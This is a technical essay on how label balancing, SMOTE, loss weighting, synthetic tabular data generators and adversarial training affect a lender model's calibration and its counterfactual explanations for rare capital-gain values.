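When a training set has too few rows of some kind, engineers often resample it by copying, dropping or inventing rows before training. This can improve what a network learns about values that the records contain, but it can't help with a capital gain of 50,000, because every resampled row takes its gain from the same records. Balancing the labels, the most common kind of resampling, also moves the decision boundary and therefore changes most counterfactuals.

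### Balancing labels and boosting rare values

The lender's table is short of approved applicants (1,000 out of 10,000) and even shorter of applicants with a capital gain (100 out of 10,000). Engineers could try to correct either shortage, and they have three simple tools:

- Random oversampling copies randomly chosen rows of the scarce kind.
- Random undersampling drops randomly chosen rows of the common kind.
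- Loss weighting keeps the table as it is and multiplies the loss on each scarce row by a fixed number. Over the whole table, a weight of 9 has the same effect on the gradient as nine copies.

To balance the labels by oversampling, engineers would copy the approved applicants until there were 9,000 of them. The lender approved 69 of the 100 applicants with a gain and refused 31. The table would then have about 621 approved rows with a gain but still 31 refused ones, so a network trained on it would learn an approval rate of 95% for applicants with a gain, instead of 69%.

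Undersampling gives the same 95% on average, but from far less evidence. It keeps only one in nine refused applicants, which leaves three or four of the 31 who had a gain. There is a 3% chance that none of the 31 remain, in which case a gain predicts approval perfectly in the training data. The risk is much greater in small subgroups. If five applicants under 30 had a gain and the lender refused two of them, there is a 79% chance that undersampling drops both and leaves only approvals in that group.

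Copying rows that contain a rare feature value doesn't change the relationship between features and label, as long as the choice of rows doesn't also depend on the label. If engineers make all 100 applicants with a gain appear ten times each, whatever their label, the table contains 690 approvals and 310 refusals among them, so the approval rate is still 69%.

Resampling can partly correct a model's predictions for rare values. With min–max scaling and an L2 penalty of 0.01, the one-layer model predicted a 16% chance of approval for applicants with a gain. Including each of these applicants ten times raised their share of the table from 1% to 9.2% and the prediction to 47%. It also reduced the chance that a batch of 64 rows contained no applicant with a gain from 53% to 0.2%. But standardising the column raised the same prediction to 66% without any copying, so it is better to try that first.

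Copying also makes coincidences look like solid evidence. Even with Firth's correction, five approvals out of five give a predicted approval rate of 92%. If engineers copy those five rows a hundred times, the prediction rises to 99.9%, although the lender has seen only five people.

None of these methods can help training select the version of the lender's network that is correct at a gain of 50,000. The three versions differ only above a gain of 5,025 and have the same loss on every row in the records, so their total losses stay equal however the rows are copied, deleted or weighted.

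### What SMOTE does to a column of zeros

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new rows instead of copying old ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, introduced it for data in which the interesting cases are rare. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe the procedure, which would work as follows on the lender's records:

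1. Take an approved applicant, for example a 40-year-old with an income of 60,000 and no capital gain.
2. Find the five approved applicants whose rows are closest to this one in straight-line distance.
3. Pick one of them, for example a 50-year-old with an income of 70,000 and a gain of 5,000.
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, for example 0.3.
5. Move that fraction of the way from the first row to the second. The new row is a 43-year-old with an income of 63,000 and a gain of 1,500, and SMOTE labels it as approved.

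In each column, the new value is x + u(n − x), where x is the first applicant's value and n is the neighbour's. If both applicants have a gain of 0, or both have 5,000, the new row has the same gain. If only one of them has a gain, the new gain falls between 0 and 5,000, a range in which no real applicant has a gain. Since u can't exceed 1, the new gain can't exceed the larger of the two, so SMOTE can't create a row with a gain above 5,000.

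How many new rows fall in the gap depends on how the engineers scaled the data. In raw units, incomes differ so much that a gain of 5,000 hardly affects which applicants count as neighbours. If SMOTE then picks neighbours without regard to gains, about 1,030 of the 8,000 new rows have a gain between 0 and 5,000, and the table would contain ten times as many invented gains as real ones. In standardised units, 0 and 5,000 are about ten standard deviations apart, so the 69 approved applicants with a gain are mostly one another's neighbours and few new rows fall in the gap. But if only five approved applicants had a gain, each would have only four others to pair with, so at least one of its five neighbours would have a gain of zero.

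The labels of these rows cause a further problem. SMOTE creates only approved applicants, so every row in the gap is an approval. In the raw-unit example, 47% of the rows with no gain are now approved, compared with 100% of the rows with a gain of 1,500 or 2,500. A flexible network could learn from this to approve almost anyone with a small gain. A counterfactual search for a refused applicant would then produce the explanation that a gain of a few hundred would have been enough, based only on synthetic applicants.

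The new rows can also contain impossible combinations of values. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues note that SMOTE is meant for continuous features and that people who use it with categories may round the results. If the lender codes its question about sold assets as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the new row with a gain of 1,500 gets a value of 0.3 for that question. This rounds to "no", so the training data now includes an applicant who has a gain but sold no assets.

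Engineers who use SMOTE should therefore keep the original table to check counterfactuals against. If they measure plausibility by the distance to the nearest training row and include the rows SMOTE invented, a gain of 1,500 will look well supported. Generative models, which learn to produce whole artificial rows, raise the same concern.

### Balanced labels multiply the odds

Balancing also changes the predicted probabilities for applicants with ordinary features. Suppose the lender approved 10 of 100 similar applicants and refused 90. Including each approved applicant nine times gives 90 approvals and 90 refusals, so the network learns a probability of 50% for people whose real chance is 10%. Undersampling has the same effect because it reduces the 90 refusals to 10.

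In general, balancing multiplies the odds of approval by

r = (approved / refused in the resampled table) / (approved / refused in the original table),

which is 1/(1/9) = 9 for the lender. If p_s is the probability from a model trained on the resampled table, the corrected probability is

p = p_s / (p_s + r(1 − p_s)).

With p_s = 50% and r = 9, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5) = 10%. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts log 9, or about 2.2.

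The refused applicant's logit without a gain was −2.2, so balancing moves her almost exactly onto the boundary, and the smallest improvement in any feature gets her approved. Someone with a real chance of 9% is only slightly further away. In the network where every 10,000 of income adds 0.4 to the logit, he would need about 58,000 more income without balancing but only 2,900 more with it. If the search used capital gains instead, the required gain would fall from about 3,900 to 190, and nobody in the records has a gain of either size.

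These counterfactuals correctly describe the balanced model. If the lender approves everyone above 50% on that model, an extra 2,900 would have changed the decision. But if the lender corrects the probabilities before deciding, the explanation is wrong unless the search also runs on the corrected model.

Balancing the training data leaves the slope for capital gain as uncertain as before, but changes which applicants get distant counterfactuals. The counterfactual of 50,000 came from a network with a shallow slope of 0.022 per standard deviation of capital gain. After balancing, that applicant is already on the boundary, so the search no longer needs to go that far. But someone with a real chance of 2% would still need a gain of about 38,000 on the balanced model.

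### Measured effects on probabilities

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested balancing in 24 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 training sets for each. They varied the number of rows, the number of features and the share of people with the rarer outcome, and trained logistic regressions with and without an L2 penalty. They also predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women.

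The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that would make the predictions right on average if added to every logit. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the predicted probabilities are too high. If balancing multiplies the odds by r, the intercept should be about −log r.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model. One model was a neural network that predicted diabetes from a survey of 253,680 Americans. The table compares the intercept the odds formula predicts with the intercepts the two teams measured.

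| Data and model | Share with the rarer outcome | Intercept without balancing | −log r | Intercept with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, logistic regression | 30% | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulations, logistic regression | 10% | −0.05 to 0.03 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulations, logistic regression | 1% | −0.05 to 0.03 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours, logistic regression | 19% | 0.05 to 0.06 | −1.44 | −1.50 to −1.32 |
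| Diabetes survey, neural network | 14% | −0.09 | −1.82 | −1.83 to −1.47 |

The formula accounts for most of the error, including the neural network's. An engineer who knows r can therefore undo most of it with a subtraction, so the harm is less alarming than the title of van den Goorbergh and colleagues' paper suggests. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated the intercept on the original training data, it returned to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly all scenarios. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* also proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data, after finding that these models' uncorrected probabilities were very poor.

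However, a single constant can't correct every error. In the simulations, SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, made the probabilities too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low even after the average was right. Undersampling failed more seriously in one scenario with 24 features, where it left only about 25 people with each outcome. Some features then separated the outcomes perfectly, so the unpenalised regression had no finite solution.

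In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to more flexible models, including random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost. They combined six algorithms with four ways of balancing the data, plus a version without balancing, and tested all 30 combinations in 18 scenarios. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the unbalanced ones. After they corrected the intercepts, a few balanced random forests and support vector machines were better calibrated.

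There is little evidence that balancing makes models better at telling people apart. If it did, having to correct the models afterwards would be a minor drawback. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, the unbalanced models always ranked people at least as well as the balanced ones. In Andersen and colleagues' diabetes network, the chance of ranking a random person with diabetes above a random person without it was 83% before balancing and 80% to 82% after. Across all their datasets, only one model ranked people noticeably better with balancing, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its chance of a correct ranking from 88% to 91%, but also made the average squared error of its probabilities seven times as large.

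These studies all concern rare outcomes in medical or simulated data. None measured how balancing affects rare feature values, and only Andersen and colleagues included ordinary neural networks.

### Weights that wear off

Another weakness of loss weighting is that its effect on neural networks can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained several kinds of networks with weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early on, but after enough training, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern in a smaller set of experiments.

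Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse this mathematically for networks that can classify every training row correctly. A rough version of the argument starts with the loss on one row, which is about e^(−z) when the network correctly approves an applicant with a large logit z. Multiplying that loss by 9 gives about e^(−(z − 2.2)), so the weight has the same effect on the loss as lowering z by 2.2. Once the network separates the training rows, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its logits larger, and a difference of 2.2 that was important when logits were around 2 becomes trivial when they are around 50.

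A lender could therefore give the 100 applicants with a gain ten times the weight and, after long training, get nearly the same network as without the weights. Copying their rows should give the same result, since copies have the same effect on the average gradient. The odds correction also becomes unreliable, because subtracting 2.2 from the logits makes the probabilities too low if the shift of 2.2 has faded during training. Engineers therefore need to check the corrected probabilities on held-out rows from the original table. In the diabetes network, most of the expected shift was still present.

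L2 penalties preserve some of the effect of importance weights by stopping the logits from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton find this awkward because the effect then depends on a penalty that engineers chose for other reasons. Dropout, which serves a similar purpose by randomly switching off units during training, made no difference. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also restores part of the effect. Some robust training methods change the importance weights during training to favour whichever group has the worst results.

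### Balancing and the quality of counterfactuals

In his Delft master's thesis, *A Study on Counterfactual Explanations*, Zagorac (2024) tested whether balancing the training data improves counterfactuals. He took three datasets on credit and income, including Adult, and removed rows until only 10% had the rarer label. He then compared counterfactuals for models trained on the original and the imbalanced data. The models were a random forest and NeuroTree, a set of decision trees with soft thresholds that gradient descent can train. Imbalance had no consistent effect on the counterfactuals.

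He then used SMOTE, undersampling or both to balance the three datasets and a fourth that was naturally imbalanced. The main outcome was implausibility, measured as the average distance between a counterfactual and a random sample of rows with the desired label. Balancing had little effect on German Credit, the smallest dataset, but generally lowered implausibility on the others. The clearest improvement was on Give Me Some Credit, the largest. With a search based on Wachter and colleagues' method, implausibility there fell from 6.1 to 3.2 with SMOTE and to 4.0 with undersampling. On Adult, it fell only from 5.6 to 5.2 and 5.1, respectively.

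Zagorac reasonably calls the overall benefit minimal, and there are two reasons not to expect it in the lender's case.

All his searches started from people with the rare label and looked for the common one. The refused applicant starts with the common label and needs the rare one, since few applicants are approved. Balancing moves the boundary away from the rare class, so a search that starts there has to go further into the common class, where there are more real rows. This could explain much of the improvement. SMOTE did lead to more distant counterfactuals on all four datasets with the search based on Wachter and colleagues' method, but mostly to closer ones with another search method. For the refused applicant, balancing brings the boundary closer, so the search would stop sooner and further from the people the lender actually approved.

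The implausibility measure also doesn't account for gaps in the data. Of the lender's approved applicants, 93% have no capital gain and 7% have a gain of 5,000. A counterfactual with a gain of 2,500 is 2,500 away from every one of them in that column, while one with a gain of 5,000 is about 4,650 away on average. The gain of 5,000 therefore gets a worse score, even though 69 approved applicants had exactly that gain. Adult contains two zero-inflated columns, but Zagorac doesn't report results for individual columns, so we can't tell from his averages whether balancing made unsupported gains more or less common.

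### When resampling is worth trying

Some models do benefit from balancing. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) found in extensive experiments that balancing improved the predictions of weak classifiers but not of strong ones. The best results came from CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, without balancing. Carriero and colleagues found that when only 2% of people had the outcome, every form of balancing improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked people, but worsened XGBoost's rankings. A lender that has to use a simple model might therefore benefit from balancing.

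Another argument for balancing, made by Chawla and colleagues, is that missing a rare case is often much worse than raising a false alarm. In the ovarian cancer data, an unbalanced model with a cut-off of 50% found only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Balancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the unbalanced model's cut-off to 19%, with a similar number of false alarms. Changing the cut-off is simpler and leaves the probabilities intact. Balancing makes more sense if the software returns only a label and has a fixed cut-off.

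Balancing the classes may also move the cut-off in the wrong direction for a lender. A cut-off of 50% on a fully balanced model is equivalent to a cut-off of 10% on the lender's original model. At that cut-off, the lender accepts up to nine mistaken approvals for each correct one. A hospital might accept nine unnecessary referrals to find one tumour, but few lenders would accept nine bad loans for each good one.

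Copying or upweighting records with rare feature values is more promising, as long as a fair number of people have those values. If a network ignores capital gains because only 100 applicants have one, this can make it use what those applicants' records show about a gain of 5,000. Engineers should first standardise the column, then count how many different people the copies come from, and check the result on real, held-out applicants with a gain. For gains of 50,000, they would need records of people who had gains of that size.

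## Can synthetic data supply the missing values?

Engineers can easily add a row with a capital gain of 50,000 to the lender's table. Deciding whether to label it "approve" or "refuse" is harder, because no applicant in the records had such a gain. The label has to come from an assumption, and a network trained on the new rows will learn that assumption.

Müller and colleagues write the probability of label y for input x as p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in the training distribution. Outside the support of that distribution, p(x) is zero, so the fraction is undefined. They recommend adding training data there to give the network labels to learn, but whoever adds the data also chooses those labels.

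### Where a label can come from

A generative model usually produces the label along with the other columns in each artificial row. If engineers fit one to the lender's 10,000 records, the new rows add no evidence about lending beyond what those records contain. The generator's built-in assumptions, such as that similar applicants get similar decisions, may fill small gaps sensibly. But at a value of 50,000, they only replace the classifier's extrapolation with the generator's.

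A simulator or a written rule adds knowledge from outside the table. If the lender's policy specifies how much of a capital gain counts towards approval, engineers can apply it to any row. But people have usually tested simulators and rules only under certain conditions. *Testing crop models to predict climate change effects* (CSA News, 2022) describes this problem for models that calculate crop growth from physical and biological processes. Tests of these models don't account for climates outside the natural variation at the sites where researchers calibrated them. The article reports a comparison of 11 models that used "space-for-time substitution", in which a place with a different climate stands in for the future. A lender could similarly test its rule on records from another lender whose customers do have large gains.

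Experts or new measurements can add real evidence about the missing values, depending on what the model predicts. If it predicts the lender's decisions, a loan officer who decides on an application with a gain of 50,000 supplies a true label, even if the applicant is invented. If it predicts repayment, the officer can only offer an opinion, so the lender would have to make some of these loans and see whether they are repaid. A few cases can be enough; for example, about twenty at a gain of 10,000 would usually identify which of the lender's three networks is right.

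### The same 200 rows with two sets of labels

In the case where the search returned a gain of 50,000, the lender had approved 12 of the 100 applicants with a gain. The network had learned a logit of −2.2 + 0.022z for the refused applicant, where z is the standardised gain. Engineers now copy each of those 100 applicants twice, raise the copies' gains from 5,000 to 50,000, and leave everything else unchanged. For simplicity, we assume that these applicants otherwise resemble the refused applicant.

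First, the engineers let the existing network label the 200 rows. Its logit at 50,000 is 0.009, just above the boundary, so it labels them all "approve". If they retrain the model on these labels and its logit remains a straight line, the slope rises from 0.022 to about 0.078. The probability of approval at 50,000 goes from 50% to 99.6%, and the refused applicant's counterfactual moves to a gain of about 14,000, which nobody in the records has either. The added confidence comes only from the network's own predictions, because the lender still hasn't made a decision about anyone with a gain above 5,000. If the engineers use the network's probabilities as labels instead of its decisions, the error on every new row is zero and retraining changes nothing.

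Now suppose the lender labels the same rows by a rule that counts a capital gain in an applicant's favour only up to 5,000, because the gain is a single payment and loan repayments are due every month. Someone with a gain of 50,000 should get the same decision as with 5,000, so each copy keeps its original label. That gives 24 approvals and 176 refusals. After retraining, the network predicts about a 12% chance of approval at 50,000, the same as at 5,000. A ReLU network can fit this with a unit that switches on just above 5,000 and cancels the remaining slope. The refused applicant would still be refused with a gain of 50,000, so that change is no longer a counterfactual explanation.

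A different lender might count gains in full and label all 200 rows "approve". Its network would be much the same as in the first case, but the lender could give a reason for the labels.

Labelling by the existing network also removes two warnings, because networks trained on these rows with different random seeds will agree about gains of 50,000, and a plausibility check will find 200 rows there. The three equally good networks gave approval probabilities of almost 100%, 69% and almost 0% at 50,000. If each network labels its own 200 rows, the first and last stay where they are and the middle one moves to almost 100%. If the lender's rule labels them instead, all three learn 69%, the approval rate at 5,000 in that example.

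The new rows affect predictions mainly near the values they contain. They provide no evidence about a gain of 2,500, and the rule doesn't specify how much such a gain should count. A logistic regression, whose logit is linear, would still approve the refused applicant at a gain of about 500,000. The lender would need labelled rows across the whole range that a search may explore.

Engineers should also keep the original mean and standard deviation when they standardise the column. If they recalculate them with the 200 new rows, the standard deviation rises from about 500 to about 6,900, and the distance between no gain and a gain of 5,000 shrinks from 10.05 standard deviations to 0.72. A penalty on large weights would then suppress much more of the effect that the model could learn from the 100 real gains.

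### How generators handle a spike at zero

A popular way to produce synthetic tables is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network generates rows, a second classifies rows as real or generated, and each trains against the other. In *QTabGAN*, Kumari, Achutha and Sivaraman (2026) credit an earlier model, CTGAN, with introducing conditional generation for tables that mix numbers and categories. During training, the generator has to produce rows with a particular category, so it can be trained more often on rare ones. This applies to categorical columns, so it helps with rare capital gains only if engineers add a yes/no column for them.

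The other technique is mode-specific normalisation. CTGAN fits a mixture of bell curves to each numerical column and describes each value by the curve it belongs to and its position within that curve, (x − η)/(4φ), where η is the curve's mean and φ its standard deviation. For the lender's column, it would fit one very narrow curve at 0 and another at 5,000. The generator outputs a curve and a position between −1 and 1, so it can only produce values close to 0 or 5,000, and never 50,000. Rounding then turns the near-zeros into zeros.

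Diffusion models gradually add random noise to real rows until only noise is left, and train a network to reverse the process. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) explains that TabDDPM uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise for numbers and a separate process for categories. *CDMD* (2026), a newer model designed to work across different tables, still uses one Gaussian noise process for all numerical columns. Because this noise is continuous, the network has to map a wide range of starting values to exactly zero, although the process treats zero like any other number.

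Mueller, Gruber and Fok (2026), in *Cascaded Flow Matching for Heterogeneous Tabular Data with Mixed-Type Features*, address this directly. They write the density of a zero-inflated column as

p(x) = π·δ₀(x) + (1 − π)·p_cont(x),

where π is the share of zeros in the spike, δ₀ a spike at zero and p_cont the continuous distribution of the other values. Their model, TabCascade, first generates the categorical columns together with a coarse category for each number, such as "zero" or "in this interval". A second network then fills in the amount where there is still something to decide. A decision tree finds the intervals, and if all the values in an interval are identical, the model treats that value as fixed. In the lender's column, this would apply to both 0 and 5,000, so TabCascade would reproduce both exactly and generate no other gain.

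The zero-inflated Poisson model, an older statistical model that *Enhancing Crash Frequency Modeling Based on Augmented Multi-Type Data* (2025) uses for comparison, has a similar split. One process generates only zeros, and the other generates counts, which can also be zero. TabCascade instead determines every zero in the first step.

Mueller and colleagues compared TabCascade with seven other generators on 12 datasets. Their main measure is a detection score, based on a separate classifier trained to tell real rows from synthetic ones. A score of 1 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and 0 means it always can. The table also shows how well the real and synthetic numerical columns match, calculated as 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Its coverage score measures how much of the variety in the real rows the generator reproduces. TabDiff and CDTD are other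 recent diffusion models.

| Generator | Detection score, Adult | Match of numerical columns, Adult | Average detection score, 12 datasets | Average coverage, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.08 | 0.915 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| TabDDPM | 0.73 | 0.985 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| TabDiff | 0.75 | 0.984 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| CDTD | 0.62 | 0.978 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| TabCascade | 0.89 | 0.989 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

TabCascade's rows are clearly the hardest to recognise, but its handling of zeros may not be the main reason. On Adult, its decision tree split each numerical column into 65.5 groups on average, so the first step determines far more than whether a value is zero. Mueller and colleagues also added parts of the design to CDTD one at a time. Generating the categorical columns first raised its average detection score from 0.52 to 0.69. Adding the coarse categories for numbers then cut the score to 0.18,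 and it recovered only when they replaced the second network with a different type.

Detection scores can also depend on trivial differences. Mueller and colleagues fixed a rounding fault that had let the classifier recognise synthetic rows mostly by their numerical precision. Rows from a generator that outputs 0.0001 instead of 0 are easy to detect for the same reason.

### Lost tails and invented combinations

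None of these scores measures the spike and the tail separately, and the match score barely reflects the tail. If a generator gave all of the lender's synthetic applicants a capital gain of zero, the cumulative distributions would differ by at most 1 percentage point. The column would score 0.99, slightly better than TabCascade's average on Adult.

The coverage scores suggest that generators lose some of the variety in real data. CTGAN averages 0.21 for coverage but 0.86 on a related score for how realistic its rows are, while TabCascade averages 0.59 and 0.98. These averages don't show whether the missing rows contain rare values in one column or unusual combinations of common ones. TabDDPM produced invalid numbers on three of the 12 datasets. Mueller and colleagues gave it the worst score among the other generators on those three, which lowers its averages.

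Common preprocessing also prevents generators from producing values outside the range of the training data. Mueller and colleagues apply, as is usual, a quantile transformation to each numerical column, which replaces each value with its rank. Standard software converts ranks back by interpolating between training values, so a generator can't produce a gain larger than the largest in the records. This prevents absurd values, but it also prevents the generator from supplying the gains of 50,000 that the lender's records lack.

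Generators can get combinations of columns wrong too. Mueller and colleagues divided each numerical column into ten bins and counted how often each bin occurred with each category of the other columns. On average, about 28% of CTGAN's rows would have to move to another combination to match the real data, compared with 5% for TabCascade. These are errors in proportions, and many of the misplaced rows may still contain possible combinations.

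Impossible rows may barely affect such averages. If every synthetic applicant with a capital gain were also recorded as having sold no assets, only 1% of the rows would be wrong. *Beyond Distribution Matching* argues that diffusion models mainly learn statistical regularities and pull rows towards dense regions, while a row's validity often depends on rules that connect the meanings of its columns. Engineers who know a rule can delete the rows that break it, but they have to write the rule down first.

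### Rows built from pairs of real applicants

Temraz and Keane (2021), in *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation*, use counterfactuals to create training rows. Their method looks for pairs of real rows that have different labels and differ in at most two features, ignoring very small differences. On the lender's records, it would work as follows:

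1. Find all such pairs. In one of them, a 40-year-old without a capital gain was refused, and a nearly identical applicant with a gain of 5,000 was approved.
2. Take a refused applicant who isn't in any pair, for example a 35-year-old without a gain, and find the most similar refused applicant who is. Suppose this is the 40-year-old.
3. Create a new row with the 35-year-old's features, but take the features in which the pair differs from the approved applicant. The new row is a 35-year-old with a gain of 5,000, labelled "approve".

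Unlike SMOTE, this method uses only values that occur in the data, so it would not create a gain of 2,500. It may also keep related features together. For example, if the approved applicant in the pair had both a gain and a "yes" to the question about sold assets, the new row would include both.

The label still rests on the assumption that a difference which accompanied approval for one applicant would also get a similar applicant approved. Temraz and Keane note that the underlying model needs to verify the new row's class. This is circular in the same way as letting the lender's network label its own rows.

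Like other ways of balancing the labels, the method inflates the approval rate among applicants with a gain, because it copies features only from approved applicants. If it created 8,000 approved rows and gave 800 of them a gain of 5,000, the rate would rise from 69% to 97%.

Temraz and Keane tested the method on 25 datasets, which they made from ten original ones by regrouping classes. They compared it with SMOTE, five variants of SMOTE, and adding no new rows. They measured AUC, which here scores how well a classifier ranks rare-class rows above the others. The method had the highest AUC on 21 datasets with random forests, 19 with nearest-neighbour models, 16 with neural networks and 10 with logistic regression.

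Some of the gains are surprisingly large. On a wine dataset with 25 rare cases among 1,482, the neural network's AUC was 0.61 without new rows, 0.70 with the best SMOTE variant and 0.98 with the pair method. However, Temraz and Keane describe validating the SMOTE methods on held-out data, while for their own method they write that the "augmented dataset was then used for testing". If the test rows included synthetic ones, the scores partly measure how easily a classifier recognises rows that the method made, so these results are weak evidence that it improves predictions for real cases.

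The method also needs enough pairs. Temraz and Keane report that fewer than 1% of rows usually belong to a pair, or about 5% if small differences count as matches. On two datasets, each of the four classifiers had the same AUC with the new method as with no added rows, probably because the method found no usable pairs. Rare feature values make usable pairs harder to find, since few applicants can serve as the other half.

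An earlier application dealt more directly with extreme inputs. In *Handling Climate Change Using Counterfactuals* (2021), Temraz, Kenny and colleagues worked with a system that predicts grass growth on Irish dairy farms from similar past cases. The system had 70,091 records from 2013 to 2018, but it predicted poorly during the 2018 drought, when grass almost stopped growing in what is normally the peak month. The researchers called a case climate-disrupted if its weather values were more than two standard deviations from the historical mean, and they used pairs of normal and disrupted cases to create more disrupted ones.

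They first found that the system tended to draw on past extreme cases when it predicted growth in disrupted periods. Adding the synthetic cases then improved its accuracy for the drought more than adding counterfactuals from DiCE did. In pilot runs, pairs that differed in three to five features were less useful.

This is better evidence than the comparison on 25 datasets, because the test was a real drought. But it covers one event and a system that looks up similar cases, so it can't show whether a neural network would extrapolate better after the same treatment. The new cases also reuse recorded weather values, so they can fill in missing combinations of extreme weather but can't supply a drought worse than any on record. *Augmenting The Weather* (2025) combines the method with SMOTE for the same task and treats climate disruption as a form of class imbalance, with many records of normal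 weather and few of extreme weather. The lender's problem is different because it has no applicants with gains of 50,000, rather than a few.

### Examples that people write

People can also write counterfactual examples. In work on text, for instance, someone edits a positive film review just enough to make it negative. The result looks like the output of a counterfactual search, but its label comes from a person who has read the edited review. If a classifier labels the review differently, the classifier is wrong, and training on the example can help correct it.

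The lender could give its loan officers real refused applications and ask which small changes would have led them to approve. It could also show them the search's counterfactuals, including the one with a gain of 50,000, and record their decisions as labels. These rows would cover the regions where the search exploits the model, and officers could reject impossible combinations before the rows are added to the training data. At least two officers should decide on each application separately, because they may disagree about a gain they haven't seen before.

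## Does robust training make predictions far from the data safer?

Engineers who can't get labelled applications with a capital gain of 50,000 may turn to robust training, which changes the loss that a network minimises. One kind, adversarial training, keeps predictions stable when an input changes slightly. Other methods lower the network's confidence on inputs unlike its training data, and a third group improves its results on rare kinds of rows. Training can achieve any of these aims and still produce a network that approves the refused applicant at a gain of 50,000.

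### Stability within a small ball

Adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the weights, xᵢ and yᵢ for a training row and its label, ℓ for the loss and δ for a change to the row. The inner maximisation looks for the change of size ε or less that makes the prediction as wrong as possible. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the original label even for the changed row.

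Engineers usually approximate the inner part in small steps. Each step moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε. A counterfactual search does nearly the same calculation, but with a distance penalty instead of a fixed limit.

Experiments often use ε = 0.3, which is a capital gain of 149 in the lender's standardised column. Training with this ε covers gains up to 149 for applicants who have none, and gains from 4,851 to 5,149 for the 100 applicants who have one. It doesn't cover gains between 149 and 4,851, and a gain of 50,000 is another 90 standard deviations away. Under min–max scaling, the same ε would correspond to a gain of 1,500, so ε means little unless engineers also report the scaling.

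Adversarial training does little to help choose among the lender's three equally good networks, which differ only in the weight c of a unit that switches on at a gain of 5,025, just inside the ball. The logits for c = 0 and c = −0.6 differ by only 0.15 at the edge of the ball, but by 54 at a gain of 50,000.

Increasing ε to 90 would cover the distance, but training could then change each applicant's age and income to any value, so the network would have to give everyone the same answer.

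Adversarial training can move a counterfactual further from the data. If the logit is linear with slopes β_j, changing each feature by up to ε can lower the logit of the correct label by at most ε·Σ|β_j|, so training favours flatter slopes. Halving the slope of 0.022, for example, would move the refused applicant's counterfactual from 50,000 to about 100,000.

### What adversarial training does to counterfactuals

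Senthilkumar (2024) measured this on real data in a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* Senthilkumar trained small ReLU networks on handwritten digits and on a table of Californian house prices. Each dataset had one ordinarily trained network and three adversarially trained ones, with ε set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3.

The thesis compares two kinds of counterfactual. For one, the search stopped as soon as the new label had a probability above 50%. For the other, it continued until further changes barely improved its objective or it reached 1,000 steps. Implausibility was the average distance from the counterfactual to the 100 nearest real rows with the new label.

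On the house prices, the strongest adversarial training lowered implausibility at the decision boundary from 1.67 to 1.20. Beyond the boundary, it raised implausibility from 2.36 to 2.76, and both weaker versions raised it too. On the digits, implausibility fell in both places. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training on the house prices moved the network's highest-scoring inputs away from the real data. Accuracy on the house prices also fell from 85.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on the digits fell by about one percentage point.

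This evidence is limited to one table and one small architecture, but it is consistent with the limited reach of the perturbation ball. Adversarial training acts directly near the training rows, and the decision boundary often runs close to them. Far beyond the boundary, the network's behaviour is a side effect of that training.

More recent results are more favourable. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), by Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, tests the adversarial part of their method alone. It had mixed effects on plausibility overall, but seemed to help substantially on four real-world tabular datasets. Altmeyer also supervised the thesis. The newer tests normally stop the search at a set probability, so they are closer to the thesis's results at the boundary than to its results further out.

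### Training a network on its own counterfactuals

The full method of Altmeyer and colleagues is the most direct attempt to make training produce better counterfactuals. It runs a counterfactual search repeatedly while the network is still learning and penalises the network for what the search finds. For the refused applicant, one round would work as follows:

1. Choose "approve" as the target label and run a gradient search from her row on the current network.
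2. Keep the result x′ if its probability of approval reaches a threshold, which was 50% for most datasets and 75% for Adult.
3. Also keep an interim row from the search, the most changed one in which every feature has moved by less than ε. This row keeps the label "refuse" and serves as an adversarial example.
4. Draw a real approved applicant x⁺ at random.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the combined loss.

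Write s for the network's score for the target label before the softmax. The combined loss is

classification loss + λ_div·[s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ_adv·(loss on the interim row) + λ_reg·[s(x′)² + s(x⁺)²].

The second term lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real approved applicant's score. As counterfactuals become more like real rows, these two effects increasingly cancel. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

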